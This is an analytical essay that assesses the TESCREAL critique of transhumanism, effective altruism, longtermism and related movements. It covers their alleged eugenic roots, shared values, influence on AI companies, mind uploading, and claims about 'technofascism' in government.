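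### The case for a bundle

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is the creed of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2010 that humans would merge with technology and spread to the stars. The rationalists here are a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong from 2009 and whose members try to make fewer reasoning errors. Effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with limited money. Longtermists count the effects of people's actions on the distant future among the most important considerations in ethics.

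According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters encouraged some people to have children and prevented others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as the core of this second wave and say the other movements are closely connected to it.

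They also find the same hope throughout the bundle, that a well-designed AGI would bring paradise, and the same fear, that a badly designed one would kill everyone. Believers therefore feel entitled to enormous resources. According to the paper, billionaires including Elon Musk, Thiel and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Meanwhile, poorer and marginalised people suffer most from the pollution and biased outputs of existing AI systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adopts the thesis and adds, following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, that the "humanity" in these utopias leaves out Black people.

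The paper's best argument is about engineering. A hospital can test a program that reads chest X-rays by giving it X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed. Nobody can test a system this way if its makers advertise it for every task, because nobody can list the tasks. Gebru and Torres therefore call such systems unsafe and want engineers to build narrower ones. An opponent might answer that nobody can list the uses of an ordinary computer either, and that governments regulate the uses instead. But these systems, unlike an ordinary computer, can give a patient medical advice that their programmers never wrote. Either way, the argument does not depend on transhumanism's links to eugenics.

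The rest of the thesis depends on the claims that the movements share members, descend from eugenics, hold the same values, and determine what AI companies do. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

### Shared members

Many leaders have been involved in more than one of these movements. Nick Bostrom wrote to the Extropians' list, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later helped found longtermism. Yudkowsky went from the same list to the Singularity Institute and then to LessWrong. Globaia, which has turned the paper into a guide to the seven movements, lists Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin as funders of rationalism. Musk called a longtermist book by the philosopher William MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy".

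The overlap is much less clear among ordinary members. The encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL* quotes Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who said he had never met a cosmist. It also reports that Gebru and Torres use "TESCREAList" for people who, in their judgement, seem to endorse "any or all" of the seven ideologies. That definition groups a nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets with an investor who plans to live forever, though they may share no beliefs. Torres has denied that every effective altruist counts, which is fairer to the nurse but leaves no clear rule for deciding who does.

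Critics have sometimes assigned people to the ideology on very little evidence. In May 2023, Gebru wrote that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, as People of Color in Tech (2023) reported. Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited Bostrom. A scientist can take Bostrom's warning seriously without wanting anyone to become posthuman. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly puts Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among the "cyberlibertarians", although Hinton wants governments to regulate AI companies and Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop them.

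Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, according to *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023). He was probably teasing his critics, and hardly anyone else has adopted the name.

### Descent from eugenics

The claim of descent from eugenics is sound for transhumanism, since Huxley campaigned for eugenics both before and after he wrote his essay on transhumanism. It is much weaker for effective altruism, whose founders began with global poverty and drew on the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must help the victims of distant famines. Some effective altruists later took up transhumanist ideas, so transhumanism influenced the movement but did not give rise to it.

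Proving where a movement's ideas came from doesn't establish what its members believe now. Galton also developed the idea of statistical correlation, but using it doesn't make a researcher a eugenicist. Transhumanists have kept some of Huxley's ideas and reversed others. The Extropians, for example, wanted a free market rather than the planned society he favored. James Hughes's plan to include genetic choice in public health insurance is at least as close to Huxley's politics as anything Thiel has funded.

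A critic who wants to show that Bostrom holds eugenic ideas should therefore quote Bostrom. His 2002 remarks on "dysgenic pressures" are evidence because he wrote them, regardless of any connection to Huxley. Jaiswal reports that the paper does quote leading figures in this way, and notes their support for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. Those quotations are evidence against the people who said such things, but the history of eugenics doesn't make them evidence against members who didn't.

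Defenders of the movements have playfully turned the critics' method against them. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, constructs a family tree for the critics and traces their talk of secular millennia to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if the tree is accurate, it doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, for the same reason that Huxley doesn't refute Hughes. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* complains that a writer can discredit any view by placing it in an arbitrary set with worse ones. That is true, but this set isn't wholly arbitrary, because Bostrom alone connects several of its members.

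### Shared values

Gebru and Torres find an obsession with intelligence throughout the bundle. They cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested on people in the movement. According to Globaia, candidates earned points only for an IQ above 120, and someone with an average IQ of 100 lost points. People who worked on AI scored highest, and those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low.

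The Centre's ranking of possible recruits shows snobbery in at least one important organisation, but it is poor evidence of eugenics because the Centre had no plan to influence anyone's heredity. Universities also rank applicants by tests that correlate with IQ.

Torres worries more about longtermist arithmetic. Bostrom has estimated that 10^52 digital lives could exist in the future. Even if there is only a 1% chance that he is right, the expected number is 10^50. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, would then save 10^30 expected lives. Bostrom's own published total is smaller, but still vastly more than the eight billion people alive today. This reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice of living people, and Torres asks what could be "off the table" for someone who accepted it.

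Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI nearly always do so because they think disaster is fairly likely and will come within decades, not because of a one-in-a-billion chance. If the chance that AI will kill everyone is 10%, the expected loss is 800 million people who are already alive, which justifies concern without counting digital descendants. Torres and the longtermists then disagree mainly about a factual question, how likely AI is to cause disaster. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan observes that a longtermist who cared only about that risk would consider banning aeroplanes.

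Brennan's reply explains how most longtermists behave, but it doesn't answer Torres's question. Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, and that they find it hard to explain why they stop where they do. Someone may follow the argument anyway. Torres cites a document in which the brother of the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and a colleague discussed buying the island nation of Nauru so that effective altruists could survive a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone else. The plan was absurd and the two men don't represent the movement, but they had access to a great deal of money.

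The Extropians, by contrast, put the individual first and rejected coercion even for the good of the whole, which rules out sacrificing a living person for any number of future ones. Torres accepts that early transhumanists thought mostly about their own survival, and dates the turn towards the far future to the 2000s. The bundle thus includes people who disagree about whether one person may be sacrificed for the good of many.

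Alexander Thomas, also a severe critic of transhumanism, makes a more modest claim about what its followers have in common. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (2024), he divides them broadly into a libertarian wing and a technoprogressive one. He finds that both treat life as an engineer would, as a set of problems with technical solutions, and that both must rank abilities before they can call a change an "enhancement". He thinks both habits suit modern capitalism very well. Readers can check this claim against what transhumanists have written, and it can be true even if Hughes and Thiel agree on nothing else.

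### Influence on the AI companies

Torres attributes the race to AGI to both ideology and the profit motive. But profit doesn't explain well why people founded DeepMind in 2010, when nobody could expect to make money from AGI soon. The documented links between the Extropians' list, the Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first investors support Torres's claim that ideology played a part. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had also received money from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch after his doctoral thesis.

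The claim is harder to establish for the present. A company that expects billions in revenue has a reason to build more capable AI whether or not its chief executive is a transhumanist. AI systems have also improved so much since 2024 that an engineer can expect general AI based on that progress alone. The paper acknowledges that many people who work on AGI don't know how close they are to these movements.

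As long as investors pay well for progress towards AGI, belief and profit would lead a company to behave in the same way. Observers could distinguish the two motives only if they conflicted. Suppose a company could earn more by selling software that designs medicines than by continuing towards AGI. If its directors chose AGI anyway, that would be good evidence of an ideology, especially if their emails gave the posthuman future as the reason. If they quietly dropped AGI for the software, that would be evidence against it.

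### The left-wing futurists

Hughes answered an early version of the thesis in June 2023, in an essay with Eli Sennesh, now a researcher at Vanderbilt University. According to *TESCREAL*, they called it a left-wing conspiracy theory whose proponents group philosophies together without understanding that some of their tenets contradict one another. They also objected that treating transhumanism as a creed for billionaires ignores what they call left futurism, the socialist and social democratic tradition of hope in technology. They were still making the case in November 2025, when Bungacast invited them to discuss what was wrong with the acronym and possible alternatives to "bourgeois futurism" in *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

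"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for Gebru and Torres's thesis. A conspiracy theorist alleges a secret plan, as Jennifer Bilek did about transgender medicine. Gebru and Torres rely largely on published books and known donations, and they don't say that anyone planned the result. But their thesis does resemble a conspiracy theory in its treatment of contrary evidence. If people who want to ban AGI and people who want it tomorrow both confirm the thesis, it is hard to think of a technologist who would count against it.

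Hughes has since weakened his position. In his September 2026 speech he attributed a single "technofascism" to Thiel, Andreessen and Musk, which also groups men with different opinions under an alarming name. He can still object that the TESCREAL label includes him.

R. U. Sirius, who edited the cyberculture magazine Mondo 2000 in the 1990s, raised the same objection with Torres in person. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* Sirius (2023) recalls that when the organisation Humanity+ met with him and asked him to create its magazine, he warned the others that he was "a leftist with a libertarian streak". One of them said he was too, and another wasn't even sure about the libertarian streak.

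Torres answered, "I recognize and affirm that." Torres explained that the word TESCREALism was meant to capture the techno-utopian vision that came out of these movements and to point to its worst aspects, which had become the most influential. Torres considered Hughes "somewhat influential", but much less so than Bostrom. Torres also conceded that altering an embryo's genes to prevent a terrible disease could be permissible, but was more worried that the technology would later create a genetic upper class.

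These concessions change the thesis. If the word refers only to the worst parts of transhumanism, nobody can use it to show that transhumanism is bad, because those parts were chosen for being bad. The remaining claim is that the worst strands won power. This is plausible, since the left outnumbered the libertarians among the World Transhumanist Association's members in 2005 but had no billionaires.

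Being on the left also doesn't guarantee that anyone else will benefit. One reader who commented on the interview had published an appeal to transhumanists in 2013 about technological inequality in Africa. Ten years later he thought they were still ignoring most of humanity and its daily problems.

### Doomers and accelerationists

Many effective altruists want governments to slow AI down, while effective accelerationists want the opposite. Torres nonetheless argues that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical", a line DAIR quotes on its page about the paper. In Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*, Torres adds that both sides expect AGI to make immortality and travel to the stars possible, and disagree only about how dangerous AGI is.

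Brennan partly agrees. Brennan argues that Republicans and Democrats would look very similar to a medieval peasant, since both think that citizens should choose their rulers and may criticise them. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out such assumptions to outsiders, but that Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it.

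The two camps' common hopes are also a poor guide to what they do. Yudkowsky would have governments bomb a data centre to prevent AI development that Andreessen calls a moral duty. Brennan notes that Torres, too, favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer than Andreessen to Yudkowsky on whether governments should halt it.

Torres has a better argument about consequences. People who fear AGI have helped to build it, because each group worries that a less careful rival will build it first. Sam Altman's remark that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI fits this argument. But a warning can backfire in this way even if the person who gave it still opposes building AGI.

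### Joining humanity or replacing it

Some technologists hope that posthumans will live beside ordinary people or develop from them. Others would be content for machines to replace humanity. In the 2025 essay that began with Thiel's hesitation over whether the human race should endure, Torres called any wish to do away with biology "digital eugenics". One way to do this would be to upload people's minds. Altman has signed up with Nectome, a start-up that would preserve his brain after death so that it could be uploaded later. The other way would be to build AIs that were never human and let them take over.

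Torres argues that uploading would not preserve anyone, because copying a mind doesn't move the self. Software can exist in many copies. If one copy of a woman's mind ran in France and another in China, and both were her, she would be in two places at once, which is absurd. This argument shows that two copies can't both be the original woman, but not that a single upload that is never copied isn't her. Similarly, an amoeba that divides can't be identical with both of the new ones, but this is no reason to think that an undivided amoeba stops existing.

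The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres quotes, calls uploading an expensive form of suicide. He is right if functionalism is false. In that case a civilisation of uploads would have replaced humanity as completely as a civilisation of robots would, even though everyone in it remembered choosing to join. Whether people who upload would be joining that civilisation or being replaced by it therefore depends partly on an unsolved question in the philosophy of mind.

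Several prominent people have welcomed the prospect of humanity being succeeded by beings that were never human. Truthdig quotes Google co-founder Larry Page's view that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, although the wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark's account of Page's position. When asked whether humanity had to survive to preserve the light of consciousness, Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, said no, and that he was working on transferring consciousness to "inorganic matter". Hans Moravec wrote that he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity will not outlast the century. In June 2025, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on AI as a "worthy successor" to humankind.

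Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, told Vox that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, and that some consider it unethical to have a "bio baby" because a child would attach them to the biological world. Lanier names none of them, so nobody can check how many there are or how serious they were. Torres says the idea has become "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley, but a few quotations and a party are too little evidence for that claim.

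The named men also differ. Verdon's answer is about what consciousness needs, and he could give it while hoping that humans flourish. According to Tegmark, Page expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free, which needn't mean a world without people. Moravec imagined the last humans in a comfortable retirement. None of them proposes to kill anyone, though someone indifferent to humanity's survival may take risks with it that others would refuse.

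Other transhumanists reject replacement. Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years trying to prevent it. Hughes wants humans and posthumans to be citizens of one democracy, and the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ expressed hope that the two would live together safely. Sirius defends Goertzel, whom Torres has often criticised, as a humanist who doesn't want to "exploit or enslave or kill off" the people now on Earth and hopes to benefit everyone. In his manifesto, Goertzel promises an indefinite lifespan through uploading "to those who choose to leave biology behind". Globaia says he wanted AGI to be a successor, not a tool. Sirius and Globaia could both be right if the successor left alone the people who declined to follow it.

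Max More's 1990 definition of transhumanism is compatible with either outcome, but a transhumanist who also accepts morphological freedom must oppose any replacement by force, because that principle protects people who don't want to change. It does not forbid a gradual replacement. If most people uploaded their minds over three centuries and the rest had few children, biological humans might die out without anyone violating another person's rights. Torres would regard that as a catastrophe, but a strict believer in morphological freedom would not object.

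### Maréchal on the believers in power

In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026), who works on technology policy, extends the thesis from companies to governments. She admits that until 2025 she thought these ideas too strange to be worth debating. She changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power" and, she says, are using that power to dismantle the institutions that keep other people safe and free. She calls their outlook technofascism and divides it into an "AI cult" and the Dark Enlightenment, another name for neoreaction.

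Her main example is Musk. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, which briefly made him the world's first trillionaire, and she says its pitch to investors relied heavily on the claim that AGI is near. She also thinks officials have accepted the cult's conclusions, for example that AI will transform the economy and people can only adapt, while ignoring the parts about uploading and posthumans. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* similarly describes "up wing" thought, the outlook that FM-2030 named, as highly influential in both the largest technology companies and the American government.

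Musk is clearly powerful, but Maréchal needs to show that particular beliefs led to particular policies. She mentions his destruction of foreign aid programmes, which many conservatives with no interest in uploading had wanted to cut for years. An investor who cares only about money would also favour lower taxes on capital gains and fewer state laws on AI, so supporting those policies doesn't show whether someone expects to become posthuman.

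A memo or sworn testimony in which an official gave the posthuman future as a reason for a decision would support her directly. So would a policy that only a believer would want, such as the government giving AIs legal rights that their owners opposed, or continuing to fund AGI after investors had decided it would never make a profit. Researchers could also check whether officials with ties to these movements decided differently from colleagues who faced the same lobbying but had no such ties.

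The record so far is mixed at best for her claim, because a cult in full control of Washington would presumably have got more of what it wanted. Jim O'Neill had run a foundation for reversing ageing, but when asked about his goals at the health department, he talked about dietary guidelines and drug approvals. Donald Trump imposed a large fee on visas for the engineers that technology companies wanted to hire, and 99 senators voted against the clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws.

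Maréchal is more persuasive about the conclusions that officials repeat. An official can conclude from what AI does that it is transforming work and science, without learning this from a believer in uploading. The further idea that people can only adapt doesn't follow, and it is false. Tennessee's legislators, for example, passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices.
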